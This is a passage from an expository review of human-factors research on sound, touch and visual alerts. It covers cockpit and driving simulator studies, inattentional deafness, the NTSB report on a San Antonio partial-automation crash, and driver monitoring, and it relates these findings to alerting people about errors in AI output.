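One of the piloting tasks was listening for radio messages. Multiple-resource theory predicts that this should interfere more with responses to sounds than to vibrations. The messages increased the average response time from 558 to 581 milliseconds, but the researchers found no sign that they slowed responses to sounds more than to vibrations. This fits better with the rival view that all tasks share a central limit.

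### Two signals in a race

A combined cue can speed up responses even if the brain never merges the two signals. In the race model, the brain processes the sound and the vibration separately, and the person responds to whichever signal it finishes processing first.

Suppose that a person responds to a sound in 500 milliseconds half the time and in 700 the other half, for an average of 600. Suppose that the same is true of a vibration, and that the two vary independently. When both arrive together, she is slow only if both signals are slow, which happens a quarter of the time:

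0.75 × 500 + 0.25 × 700 = 550 ms

She gains 50 milliseconds simply because she has two chances of a quick response.

To find out whether the brain does more than this, researchers look at the fastest responses. If the signals only race, every quick response to a combined cue must come from a quick sound or a quick vibration. So for any time limit *t*:

share of combined-cue responses by *t* ≤ share of sound responses by *t* + share of vibration responses by *t*

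In a race model, the response is triggered by whichever signal is processed first. If 10% of responses to sound alone and 8% of responses to vibration alone come within 400 milliseconds, then at most 18% of responses to the combined cue can be that fast under this model. If 25% were, the two signals would have reinforced each other.

The responses in this experiment never exceeded the limit, so a race is enough to explain the results, although a small amount of merging could also have occurred. A race may also explain why the combined cue helped only busy people. When people had no other task, they responded to the sound so much sooner than to the vibration that the sound would have won nearly every race. When they were multitasking, the two response times were much closer, and adding a second cue helps most when both cues are about equally fast.

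The misses fit a simple race model less well. If a person missed 10% of sounds and 15% of vibrations for unrelated reasons, she would miss both together only 1.5% of the time. People in this experiment missed combined cues about as often as sounds alone, so whatever made them miss a sound probably made them miss a vibration too. They may have been fully absorbed in another task for a moment, or noticed the cue but not pulled the trigger within two seconds. An extra channel helps little in either case.

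### Why these results say little about rare errors

Gaillet and colleagues kept the belt's vibration weak so that people would feel it without hearing it. People with no other task detected it almost every time, but they took 63 milliseconds longer than with the sound, which suggests that the vibration was less salient. The extra misses therefore don't show that touch is a poor channel, and a stronger vibration might have reversed the result.

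Targets also came every five seconds on average. The pointer on Mackworth's clock skipped a step only about once every two minutes, and a reasonably good AI system might warrant an alert only a few times a day. Someone who expects a buzz at any moment is more prepared for it than the manager on her conference call. Five-minute blocks are also too short to show much of the vigilance decrement.

The combined cue's benefit of fifty milliseconds may matter to a pilot with a collision warning, but the manager needs perhaps a minute to open the contract and find the clause. The share of cues she misses matters far more than how fast she responds, and the combined cue did not clearly reduce the share of missed cues.

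### Missing a clear vibration

People can miss a touch they would normally feel because their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional numbness. *Out of Touch?* (Murphy and Dalton, 2016) tested whether a demanding visual task could cause it. Sixteen people looked for an X or an N in a ring of six letters shown for a tenth of a second. The other letters were either all small o's (low perceptual load) or similar-looking capitals such as H, K and W (high load). On half the trials, one palm received a vibration lasting a fiftieth of a second. After each search, people reported whether they had felt a vibration.

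| Visual task | Vibrations reported | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 91% | 14% | 2.84 |
| High load | 88% | 31% | 1.99 |

(The last column averages each person's own d′, so it differs from what the formula gives for the average rates.)

When people could ignore the letters, they judged 97% or 98% of trials correctly, so the vibration was easy to feel. Under high load they became worse at telling whether it had happened, with no clear change in how much evidence they needed before reporting it. The number of vibrations they imagined changed most. Half the trials had a real vibration, so about a quarter of the vibrations they reported under high load were imagined (31 out of every 119). People waiting for an occasional alert, rather than answering yes or no every few seconds, would probably imagine fewer, but Murphy and Dalton say this still needs testing.

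An unexpected touch is much easier to miss. In a 2018 experiment by the same two researchers, 92% of people noticed a brief, unexpected vibration during an easy task, but only 31% noticed it during a hard one.

The vibrations in both experiments lasted only a fiftieth of a second, so a longer buzz might still get through. Murphy and Dalton (2023) tested a signal lasting three and a half seconds in *Losing Your Touch?*. An experimenter drew strips of fabric across the fingers of both of a participant's hands, which were hidden from the participant's view. Participants judged whether two successive strips felt the same to the left hand. On the eighth trial, six small devices on the right forearm tapped it one after another. Anyone who did not report the taps received them again, this time with instructions to ignore the fabric.

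| Taps | Noticed | Missed, but felt with full attention | Not felt even with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, moving up the arm (26 people) | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| Weak, in random order (30 people) | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| Stronger, moving up the arm (29 people) | 62% | 31% | 7% |

The taps that moved up the arm were meant to feel like a crawling insect, but people noticed them no more often than taps in random order. The strength of the taps seemed to matter more. Among people who could feel the taps, 68% missed the weak moving taps and 33% missed a run of six stronger ones. These percentages come from separate small experiments, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

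Touch may be somewhat harder to overlook than sound. In an earlier experiment by Dalton and Fraenkel, 70% of people following one conversation in a recording failed to notice someone else in the recording claiming to be a gorilla. Murphy and Dalton treat the comparison as tentative because it is unclear whether the two main tasks were equally absorbing. People in the touch experiment had also used the tapping devices in an earlier task, so they may have partly expected to feel something from them.

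### Changes and collisions

People can also miss a change in a touch they are attending to. In experiments on tactile change blindness, participants feel two patterns of touch in succession and say whether the two differ. Murphy and Dalton report that participants often miss changes even though they know one may occur, and that they do better when their attention is directed to the likely place. Part of the difficulty is remembering the first pattern while feeling the second. A belt that vibrated continuously to show the state of three AI agents would therefore be a risky way to announce an error, because the user would have to notice a change in one of the vibrations, which is harder than noticing a vibration that starts when the belt is still.

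An unexpected buzz can make people miss another that follows soon after. In *It's All in the Timing*, Asplund, Obana and colleagues (2020) had people say which of four fingers had received a strong vibration in a rapid series of weaker ones. They had no second task. On one trial in six, an unexpected buzz at the wrist came 350 milliseconds before the target, and correct answers fell from 84.7% to 71.4%. In a separate group, where the surprise was a sound, they fell from 86.3% to 81.5%. The wrist buzz increased wrong answers for distant fingers about as much as for neighbouring ones, so people seemed to have missed the target altogether and guessed.

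The harm did not last long. In further experiments, people had to recognise a vibration pattern on one finger, and a surprising wrist buzz just over a second before the pattern caused no overall loss. After people had felt the buzz many times, it began to help. This matters for coded vibrations like those tested with the water tanks, where Hameed and colleagues suggested giving a reference pulse first. A watch that buzzes to get attention should probably wait about a second before delivering its message.

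### Missing a clear alarm

People can also fail to notice an audible sound because their attention is elsewhere, which is called inattentional deafness. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (Dehais et al., 2014), 28 general aviation pilots each made two landings in a simulator, and an alarm sounded during both. Every pilot noticed the alarm when nothing else was wrong, but 11 of them (39%) did not report it or respond to it properly when they were also coping with windshear, a sudden change of wind that is dangerous close to the ground.

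Pilots seemed more likely to notice the alarm if they had heard it before. Of the eleven who missed it in the windshear, only three had made the ordinary landing first, so the other eight must have met the windshear first. If half the pilots flew in each order, the miss rates were 21% and 57% respectively.

A pilot flying in strong wind may not respond to an alarm because she is deaf to it, or because she heard it and sensibly left it for later. To tell these apart, researchers have recorded electrical activity from the scalp. They look mainly at the N100, an early response linked to the brain's hearing areas, and the P300, a later response that appears when a person detects a signal she is looking out for.

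In *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues (2015) had students decide whether a simulated aircraft could land while they listened for a rare tone. On the harder decisions, the students missed more than 31% of the tones. Their P300 was much smaller on those trials, but their N100 was unchanged, as if the sound had reached the brain's hearing areas but was not processed further. Two flight studies found that both responses were affected. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, 13 pilots in a motion simulator missed 57.7% of alarms in a difficult scenario, and both responses were weaker for the missed alarms. In *A pBCI to Predict Attentional Error Before it Happens*, ten volunteers missed 36% of alarms while flying a real aircraft through a demanding flight.

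So at least some missed alarms involve a failure of perception, although the results differ on how early it begins. This may be partly because the studies made different comparisons. Giraudet and colleagues compared hard decisions with easy ones, so their hard trials included many tones that people had detected, whereas the motion-simulator study compared missed alarms with detected ones.

If sounds get lost early, changing the sound itself might help. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) reports a benefit from rough, grating alarms when people are under high mental workload.

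### Busy eyes or a busy mind

In *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the effects of a crowded screen and a demanding task on whether people miss sounds. Twenty students guided aircraft along a corridor in an air traffic control simulation, clicked on warnings beside other aircraft, and pressed a button whenever they heard a high tone among lower ones.

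The students missed 2% of the high tones with no other task, 29% while guiding one aircraft and 46% while guiding two. The number of stationary aircraft cluttering the screen made no difference. False alarms did not change significantly, so the students had become less sensitive to the tones rather than more reluctant to report them.

In an earlier version of the simulation, where the software calculated each new heading, people missed only about 6% of the tones in the harder condition. In this version, the students had to calculate the headings in their heads. Causse and colleagues think this mental arithmetic was a main cause of the extra misses, which is consistent with misses being common even with one aircraft.

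Two features of the design weaken the comparison. The second aircraft always arrived halfway through a session, so some of the rise from 29% to 46% could be due to tiredness or boredom. The on-screen score also dropped for mistakes with the aircraft but not for missed tones, so the students had good reason to neglect the tones, as an operator may with a reliable gauge.

Other experiments have found that purely visual demands do affect hearing. In four experiments, *Load-induced inattentional deafness* (Raveh and Lavie, 2014) found that people were consistently less sensitive to a tone when a visual letter search was harder. This happened even when the tone came on half the trials and people reported it before the letter, so forgetting can't easily explain it. *The unnoticed zoo* describes an earlier study in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy visual task, compared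 with 7 during a hard one. However, it also describes four experiments that found no such effect when the main task was a listening task.

Causse and colleagues suspect that the hard visual task in that earlier study, comparing the lengths of lines, also took mental effort. If so, someone checking whether a figure in an AI summary is correct could be more likely to miss an alert than someone glancing around a cluttered dashboard. A person carefully checking one output might then be among the hardest to alert about another.

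The students' pupils were also slightly smaller just before they missed a tone. Hard mental effort usually enlarges the pupils, and the researchers interpret the smaller size as a sign of a brief lapse of attention. A person who is overloaded for an hour can still have lapses that last a second or two.

### Why the pilots felt nearly every buzz

These findings seem to conflict with the wrist studies, in which instructor pilots noticed nearly every vibration even while managing cockpit automation. The experiments differ in several ways, and no one has tested those differences separately.

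Differences in vibration strength probably explain part of the gap. The belt was designed to vibrate weakly, and people missed fewer forearm taps when the taps were stronger. The wrist tactors were meant to alert pilots, so they were probably easier to feel than the belt, although nobody has compared the two directly.

The time allowed for a response may matter as much. The pilots with vibrations took about two seconds to respond to one kind of event, so many of those responses would have counted as misses under the belt experiment's two-second rule. Some of the 11% may likewise have been people who felt the belt but were slow to pull the trigger, especially since they were using the same joystick to keep the cursor on target.

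The pilots also knew that a vibration meant a mode change, which mattered to them because it affected the aircraft they were flying. The taps on the forearm were unexpected and meant nothing. Expectation can't explain everything, since people wearing the belt knew that a target was coming every few seconds. But their targets had no connection with the gauges or the fuel, so responding to them was an extra task, while the pilots' cue was part of their main job.

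Where the cue is placed on the body seems to matter less, though the evidence is thin. People wore the belt over light clothing, which may have dulled the vibration a little. But people missed many of the forearm taps, which began only five centimetres from the wrist, so placing a cue near the wrist doesn't guarantee that people will notice it.

Finally, the pilots had long practice at dividing their attention in a cockpit, while people in the belt experiment had spent 15 minutes learning four unfamiliar tasks. In this respect, a developer supervising agents in her usual software may resemble the pilots more, and an office worker who has just begun using an agent the belt group.

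A vibration that signals a rare AI error would give users only some of the advantages the pilots had. The designer can make it strong and let the user feel it beforehand, and the user will know what it means. But the user may not have felt one for days, and the error may be unrelated to what she is doing at the time.

For such a cue, a second buzz later may help more than a tone played with the first. Suppose she misses 11% of buzzes, mostly because of lapses that last a few seconds. A tone that arrives with the buzz falls into the same lapse. If the watch buzzes again 20 seconds later unless she has responded, and her state by then is unrelated to her state at the first buzz, she will miss both only about 1% of the time (0.11 × 0.11). She could miss both more often during a long stretch of hard work, so a mark should also stay on the screen until she has dealt with it.

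## Drivers monitoring automated cars

A driver's job depends on how automated the car is. Under partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road throughout and steps in when something goes wrong. Under conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may look away and do something else, but must take back control when the car issues a takeover request, such as a beep or a seat vibration.

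A partially automated car can therefore make errors that the driver has to notice without any alert, while a conditionally automated one is supposed to give the driver a cue. Researchers have mostly studied both situations in driving simulators, where the automation is simulated and drivers are given a second task. The crash described below involved a real driver-assistance system on a public road.

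### Calling the driver back

Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2017), in *Take-over again*, had 24 people sit in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while they searched a tablet beside them for a circle slightly larger than the others. Roughly every two minutes, a stationary car appeared in their lane. About seven seconds before they would have hit it, they got two beeps, two vibrations from the seat, or both together.

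The table shows the average time from the request to each stage of the response, based on 21 people for each type of request.

| | Beeps | Seat vibrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First touch of the steering wheel | 1.83 s | 1.92 s | 1.67 s |
| Deliberate turn of the wheel | 2.91 s | 2.90 s | 2.67 s |
| Car two metres from the centre of its lane | 5.22 s | 5.20 s | 4.96 s |

Nobody hit the stationary car. People touched the wheel significantly sooner when the request combined beeps and vibrations than when it used vibrations alone, but not significantly sooner than when it used beeps alone. The time they took to start steering deliberately did not differ significantly between the three requests.

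A head start of 0.2 seconds could still matter in an emergency. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared loses this much speed in that time:

0.2 × 8 = 1.6 m/s ≈ 6 km/h

With seven seconds available, though, drivers could grab the wheel at once and then take their time over the lane change.

The beeps and vibrations were not matched for salience, a common problem in comparisons of sound and touch. The beeps were very loud, at 105 decibels measured with a phone app, and people found them more annoying than the vibrations. They rated the request that combined the two as the most useful.

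Petermeijer and colleagues did not test a visual request, because they wanted to study drivers whose eyes were busy. They describe a simulated lane-change test by Nukarinen and colleagues, in which people responded faster to vibrations from the seat or a pair of glasses than to visual cues. They also describe a 2006 experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which adding a vibrating seat and a pulse of the brakes to a warning that used sight and sound made drivers brake 0.4 seconds later. One possible reason is that people experience poorly matched signals as separate events and have to interpret each one.

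Average response times also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues) cites a review which found that some people took up to 15 seconds to resume control in urgent situations. Suppose drivers have 3 seconds to respond, and two warnings both produce an average response time of 2 seconds. If response times follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds for one warning and 1 second for the other, fewer than one driver in a thousand will respond too late to the first warning, compared with about 16% for the second.

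The drivers in the simulator probably did better than most people would on a real road. They had practised, they knew requests would come, and they received 18 in just over half an hour, whereas someone who owns a reliable car might go weeks without one.

### Which way to steer

A seat that vibrates on only one side might help a driver choose where to steer. In the same experiment, a third of the requests came from the left, a third from the right and a third from both sides, but the researchers did not tell the drivers this. Both neighbouring lanes were empty, so drivers could safely steer either way.

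Drivers passed to the left of the stationary car after 92% of the requests from the left, 90% of those from the right and 90% of those from both sides. Most had not noticed that the requests came from different directions. German traffic rules forbid overtaking on the right on motorways, so drivers probably passed on the left out of habit.

A vibration on the left could mean "steer left" or "danger on the left". In simple laboratory tasks, people respond faster when they have to move towards a signal, but in realistic driving tasks, where they can see the danger before they respond, they are faster when they have to steer away from it. Designers therefore have to choose one meaning and teach it to drivers.

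Training seems to help. In a later study, Petermeijer and colleagues told people what the vibrations meant and let them practise, and about 80% to 90% of their responses were then in the correct direction. The other 10% to 20% would still be dangerous if there were a lorry in the wrong lane, so drivers would have to look before following the vibration.

### When the car gives no warning

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks), studied silent failures under partial automation. Thirty people each experienced 12 failures in a moving simulator. Each time, the automation switched off and the steering wheel shifted by a fifth of a degree, which moved the car very slightly sideways. A dashboard icon changed, but no sound or vibration drew attention to it.

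On one drive, people read words aloud from roadside signs, which kept their eyes on the road. On the other, they also searched for upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen in the centre of the car.

Drivers eventually took over after all 360 failures, but they took about 2.2 seconds on average with the arrows and 1.5 seconds without them. The article appears to print these two averages the wrong way round, but it states clearly that the arrows slowed people down. The centre of the car strayed into another lane 35 times with the arrows and 15 times without them.

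This detection rate is far higher than the one in the flight simulator, where people working on other tasks missed most of the automation's failures. One reason is that when steering fails, the car soon drifts so far that the driver can hardly miss it. The wrong notice period in the manager's summary doesn't become more obvious over time, and nothing draws her attention to it until somebody acts on it.

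The drivers also knew the automation would fail, which it did every one to three minutes. They got faster with practice, averaging 2.2 seconds on the first failure of each type and 1.6 seconds on the third. In two other simulator experiments, people doing a second task responded quickly to obvious events, such as a pedestrian crossing or the car ahead braking, but often did not react when the automation failed without an obvious sign.

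During a 40-minute simulated drive with partial automation, people watching for hazards that represented possible failures showed a vigilance decrement, detecting fewer hazards as time passed. They also did worse when the researchers made monitoring more demanding by changing how predictable the hazards' locations were and how often events occurred. The drives in Louw's experiment lasted only about 12 minutes each, too short to show much of this decline.

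### Why a fast response can be a bad one

Louw and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner on bends (1.5 seconds) than on straight roads (2.4 seconds). Yet 32 of the 50 excursions into another lane happened on bends.

Some geometry explains why. A car that goes straight on at a bend drifts sideways by roughly this distance:

drift = (speed × time)² / (2 × radius of the bend)

The simulated bends had a radius of 1,000 metres, and the car travelled at 70 mph, or about 31 metres per second. If it went straight on, it would be 1.1 metres off course after 1.5 seconds and 2 metres off after 2 seconds, which is more than half the width of a motorway lane. Drivers noticed the drift sooner on bends because it grew so quickly, but that also left them less time to correct it.

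In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) measured how much time drivers had left when they took over. They subtracted the driver's response time from the time the car would take to leave the road if nobody steered. If a failure would take the car off the road in 2 seconds and the driver responds in 1.5, she has half a second left. If a gentler failure would take 6 seconds and she responds in 3, she has taken twice as long to respond but has 3 seconds left.

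In a simulator study by Mole and colleagues, the automation developed a steering bias, ranging from negligible to urgent, on a tight bend. On some drives, people also listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button when they heard either of two targets, and kept count of each. People took longer to respond to gentler failures. Both the severity of the failure and the memory task affected the speed and variability of people's responses and how they corrected the steering. A statistical model that included these variations predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

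Listening may interfere less than looking. Mole and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of planned takeovers in which second tasks generally slowed drivers' responses, but listening-only tasks made little difference. This fits multiple-resource theory, since a listener can keep watching the road. But a driver can respond promptly and still misjudge the traffic, so the finding doesn't show that a phone conversation is harmless.

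Drivers can also hit a hazard while looking at it. Louw and colleagues cite a test-track study by Victor and colleagues in which more than a quarter of drivers hit a stationary car or a rubbish bag, even though they were looking at it and had received detailed instructions about the system's limits. Some drivers may have seen the obstacle and waited for the automated system to avoid it.

### Continuous signals through the seat

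A car could keep its driver informed throughout the journey, as well as issuing sudden takeover requests. Petermeijer and colleagues mention two designs that use touch. Telpaz and colleagues built a seat for automated driving that vibrated to show where other vehicles were. Gray and colleagues gave people driving manually a collision warning whose vibrations moved up or down the body according to how fast the driver was closing on the vehicle ahead.

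Neither signal conveyed the automation's level of confidence. A designer could convey this by making the seat pulse faster as lane markings faded or the cameras lost their view of the road. The driver would then get some notice before the automation disengaged, and could start watching the road sooner.

People can miss changes in a vibration pattern, an effect called tactile change blindness, so the seat should probably vibrate only when the car's confidence is low.

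Even then, the seat would give no warning when the software made an error with low measured uncertainty. Mole and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to detect one edge of its lane and follows another marking instead. If the software identifies that marking as the lane edge, its measured uncertainty may stay low, and the seat will stay still while the car drifts. Highlighting uncertain text has the same weakness.

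### The San Antonio crash

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was using BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. The most detailed account is *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on this crash and another in Philadelphia eight days later.

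BlueCruise tracks the driver's gaze with a camera on the steering column. If he looks away from the road for five seconds straight, the car displays a warning and usually sounds a chime. If he is looking at the instrument panel, the warning appears there first and the chime follows three seconds later. If he still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a touch alert, and finally brakes.

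The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph. The distances below assume that its speed was constant.

| Time before impact | Distance from the Honda | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 s | 970 m | Visual warning and chime |
| 12 s | 400 m | Honda comes into clear view |
| 8 s | 270 m | Second visual warning and chime |
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | 170 to 120 m | Driver looks at the central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | 120 to 107 m | Looks at the road |
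| 3.2 to 1.6 s | 107 to 53 m | Looks at the screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | 53 to 40 m | Looks at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | 40 to 7 m | Looks at the screen |
| Last 0.2 s | 7 m to impact | Looks at the road |

The screen was giving him directions to a charging station. He neither braked nor steered, and nor did the car.

The second alert came when the Honda was already in view. He probably looked up, because the car did not go on to its more urgent warnings. But the alert was about his gaze and gave him no information about the Honda, and three seconds later he was looking at the screen again.

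The driver's last three glances at the road were very short for the judgement he had to make. On a lit road with little traffic, drivers can tell that a vehicle ahead has stopped mainly because it looms, or grows larger in view. The Honda's apparent width grew by only about an eighth during the first glance and by about a third during the second, but by then he had little more than a second to act.

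He also had no reason to expect a stopped car. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people saw brief clips of road scenes. When 1% of the clips contained a hazard, people missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

The car gave no warning, partly by design. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow down for vehicles it has never detected moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking for no reason on a fast road is dangerous. In signal detection terms, Ford set a strict criterion, which reduced false alarms but left the driver to catch the resulting misses. The owner's manual did not mention the cruise control's limit. The separate emergency braking system was on but did not detect a hazard, and Ford told investigators it would not have expected the system to do so in those conditions.

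Afterwards, the driver did not recall any alerts from the car. According to Ford's notes, he maintained that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". People who checked their dictation by ear were just as confident, and they missed more than half of the errors.

The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted by the navigation screen and relied too much on the automation. The distraction is well documented, but the overreliance is more of an inference, because people also look at navigation screens when they drive manually. Several on-road studies cited in the report, including one from 2025, support that inference because they found that drivers do more unrelated things when partial automation is on. Still, we can't tell from one crash whether this driver would have looked up more often without the automation.

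### Monitoring the driver

Unlike nearly all the other cues discussed so far, the gaze alerts in the Ford respond to the driver's behaviour, so they don't depend on a detector that recognises the machine's errors. In principle, they can help drivers catch silent errors, which ordinary alerts cannot.

The value of attention alerts depends on how well the software measures attention. In the Ford, a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the five-second timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 would have his eyes off the road 96% of the time and never get an alert. Throughout the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the system classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

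A system could instead add up the time spent looking away. For example, it could keep a warning on whenever the driver had looked away for at least 10 of the previous 30 seconds. Even if this driver's looks away were as short as the two alerts allow, he would have passed that limit by the second alert, and the warning would have stayed on until the crash. He might not have responded to it, though. The rule would also warn many drivers who were in no danger, and they might start to ignore the warnings.

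The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness, which is that a monitoring system can record drivers as watching the road when they are looking at a phone. The driver, who was impaired by alcohol and speeding through roadworks, hit two stopped cars and killed two people. The system recorded her eyes as on the road for the last five seconds before the crash, but she was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had someone look at a phone in that position in a similar car, the system recorded the person as looking through the windscreen. Like the eye trackers in the flight simulator, the camera measured only where the eyes pointed.

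Some cars check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, and the evidence that this helps is mixed. In a simulator experiment with 91 people, drivers who kept a hand on the wheel responded better than those who did not. In another study, a hands-on requirement did not prevent drivers from responding late or crashing when a hazard appeared without a warning.

The experiment with 91 people also tested the reverse arrangement, in which people drove and the automation stepped in only when the monitoring system classified them as distracted. Everyone did a visual memory task at the same time. People who supervised the automation were more distracted and failed to respond to more hazards than people who drove with this backup or with no automation at all. Giving people an active role in driving may keep their attention on the road better than reminding them to watch.

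As of March 2026, the United States had no standard performance requirements for driver monitoring. The NTSB recommended that regulators require systems that minimise driver disengagement and complacency. It also asked Ford to detect accumulated short distractions, distinguish glances at the road from glances at a phone in the same line of sight, and time its alerts to minimise how long drivers look away. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, already gives its top rating only to cars that detect repeated glances away from the road.

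Gaze is a more useful guide in a car than at a desk. A driver looking at her lap can't see the road, but a programmer can look straight at a faulty line and miss the fault, which may be why gaze data did not predict which programmers would fix the silent defects. Office software could monitor actions instead. If the manager tried to forward the summary without having opened the contract, the software could prompt her to check the figures first, even if no detector had found an error in them. But she could satisfy this check by briefly opening the contract, much as a driver can reset the Ford's timer with a glance.

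## Pooled comparisons of visual, sound and touch cues

Results for touch cues differ between experiments. Instructor pilots felt nearly every wrist vibration, while people wearing a vibrating belt missed more vibrations than sounds. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect and find what makes it larger or smaller. The meta-analyses described here cover experiments on computer interfaces, vehicle control and other signals, not AI output.

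Some experiments measure seconds and others percentages, so researchers convert the results to a common scale. One such scale is Hedges' g:

g ≈ improvement in the average / standard deviation

If response times have a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds and an extra cue makes people 0.25 seconds faster on average, g is about 0.5.

### Adding a channel to the screen

Burke, Prewett and colleagues (2006) pooled 43 studies that compared visual feedback alone with visual feedback plus sound or touch (*Comparing the effects of visual-auditory and visual-tactile feedback on user performance*). They examined the effects on reaction times, performance scores and error rates, and whether those effects depended on workload and the number of tasks.

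A closely related meta-analysis covered only the effect of adding touch feedback. The last column of the table gives its results as the share of people without touch feedback who would do worse than the average person with it, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| What the analysis compared | g | Share outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.38 | 65% |
| Reaction time | 0.63 | 74% |
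| Performance scores | 0.62 | 73% |
| Experiments with several tasks | 0.77 | 78% |
| Experiments with a high workload | 0.84 | 80% |

Touch therefore seems to help most when people are busy, as it did in the cockpit experiment. But the meta-analysts could not control the workload in each experiment, and researchers who gave people a lot to do may also have used stronger vibrations or simpler messages, which could explain part of the difference.

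The overall figure is well below those for speed and performance scores, so touch must have helped less with the other outcomes measured, probably error rate, which was the third outcome in the analysis by Burke and colleagues. Similarly, the shoulder buzzer got people to the gauges sooner but didn't clearly improve their answers.

Feedback also differs from an alert, so part of the benefit in these studies may not carry over to alerts. A mouse that vibrates when the pointer reaches an icon confirms something the user is already attending to, while an alert about an AI error has to draw attention away from something else.

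*Auditory-Visual Redundancy in Vehicle Control Interruptions* (Wickens, Prinet and colleagues, 2011) pooled 29 studies in which a second task interrupted people controlling a simulated vehicle. The benefit of presenting the interruption by both sight and sound depended on the task, and it helped when people had to notice the interruption or work out where something was.

Two channels can also carry different parts of a message. Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, tested 30 people in a simulated armoured vehicle. A map showed the type and direction of enemy obstacles, while a sound alerted people when one appeared. People understood the situation better with both cues than with either alone. Part of that gain may have come from using the sound as a signal to look at the map.

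In that experiment, the display marked abnormal instrument readings by either turning the text red or enlarging it. People scored lower on questions about the situation when the text was enlarged, which was the stronger cue. Pei and colleagues think the larger text drew too much attention to the instruments.

In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi-sensory cues* (2013), Hancock, Mercado and colleagues had 60 people look for targets across several screens. Each person searched with no extra cue, with a touch cue, with a sound cue, and with both. The extra cues made successful searches significantly and substantially faster. This is good evidence that a cue helps someone who doesn't know which screen to look at, but it doesn't show that a vibration would work better than an equally noticeable flash.

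### Replacing a visual cue

A designer might use a vibration to replace a mark on the screen rather than to accompany it. Suppose the manager notices an amber mark beside a paragraph 80% of the time and a buzz at the wrist 95% of the time. She finds the wrong figure in 90% of the cases where she notices the mark, but in only 50% of those where she notices the buzz, because she then has to search the whole summary.

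| Cue | Noticed | Error found |
|---|---|---|
| Mark alone | 80% | 72% |
| Buzz alone | 95% | 48% |
| Both | 99% | 89% |

With these invented numbers, the buzz is easier to notice than the mark but worse to use alone. The last row is based on the assumptions that she misses the two cues for unrelated reasons and that noticing only the buzz makes her look at the screen and find the mark. If she always missed the mark when she missed the buzz, she would notice at least one cue 95% of the time and find about 86% of the errors, still more than with either cue alone.

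*Supporting Interruption Management and Multimodal Interface Design* (Lu, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) provides the main evidence on replacing one channel with another. It reports three meta-analyses of how the channel of an interrupting task affects performance. According to *Effect of Redundant Haptic Information on Task Performance during Visuo-Tactile Task Interruption*, people performed better when a touch task interrupted a visual one than when a second visual task did. Later researchers also cite Lu and colleagues for the finding that touch suits simple cues better than complex ones. A vibration is therefore a reasonable way to prompt someone to look at the summary, but not to explain that the notice period in paragraph four may be wrong.

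This result fits multiple-resource theory if touch has its own resources, which Wickens had not yet added to his model in 2008. *Multi-modal Interruptions on Primary Task* describes a 2016 experiment by Scerra and Brill that supports adding them. People counted touch signals while doing a second task that used sight, sound or touch.

*Multi-modal Interruptions on Primary Task* predicts that, if touch is a separate channel, people should respond faster to an interruption that comes through a different sense from their main task. But someone whose main task relies on touch might still notice a buzz quickly, because she is already attending to her skin. The theory is mainly about how well people do two tasks at once, which is different from how quickly they notice a cue.

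Studies disagree about whether moving an alert off the screen protects the main task. In the 29 vehicle-control studies, people did better on the interrupting task when it came by sound instead of sight, but generally controlled the vehicle no better. But when 62 people tracked a moving target while responding to simple icons or tones, the icons disrupted their tracking more than the tones did. They also found the work least demanding with tones, provided there was no background noise.

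In that tracking experiment, each alert affected performance for about 1.5 seconds, so the invented detector's 67 alerts a day would disrupt work for less than two minutes in total. Kosch (2020), in *Workload-Aware Systems and Interfaces for Cognitive Augmentation*, cites a much longer 10 to 15 minutes before people return to a task after an interruption. Not every alert can take that long, since 67 alerts at 10 minutes each would take more than 11 hours. The shorter figure applies when someone presses a key and carries on tracking, and the longer one when someone leaves the task for another, such as opening a contract.

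Touch signals may be particularly useful for stopping an action. In a stop-signal task, people begin a quick response and must cancel it if a signal appears. Friehs, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2024), in *A touching advantage*, found that people did better with touch signals than with visual ones when the rest of the task was visual. A buzz just as the manager moves to click "forward" would be a similar case. However, she would need more time to cancel than a laboratory task allows, and the software would need some basis for triggering the buzz.

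*The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers' Response Time* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) synthesizes research on visual, sound and touch warnings, alone and combined. Its outcome is how fast drivers respond, and speed matters less to someone reviewing AI output than to a driver.

### A vibrating glove that slowed people down

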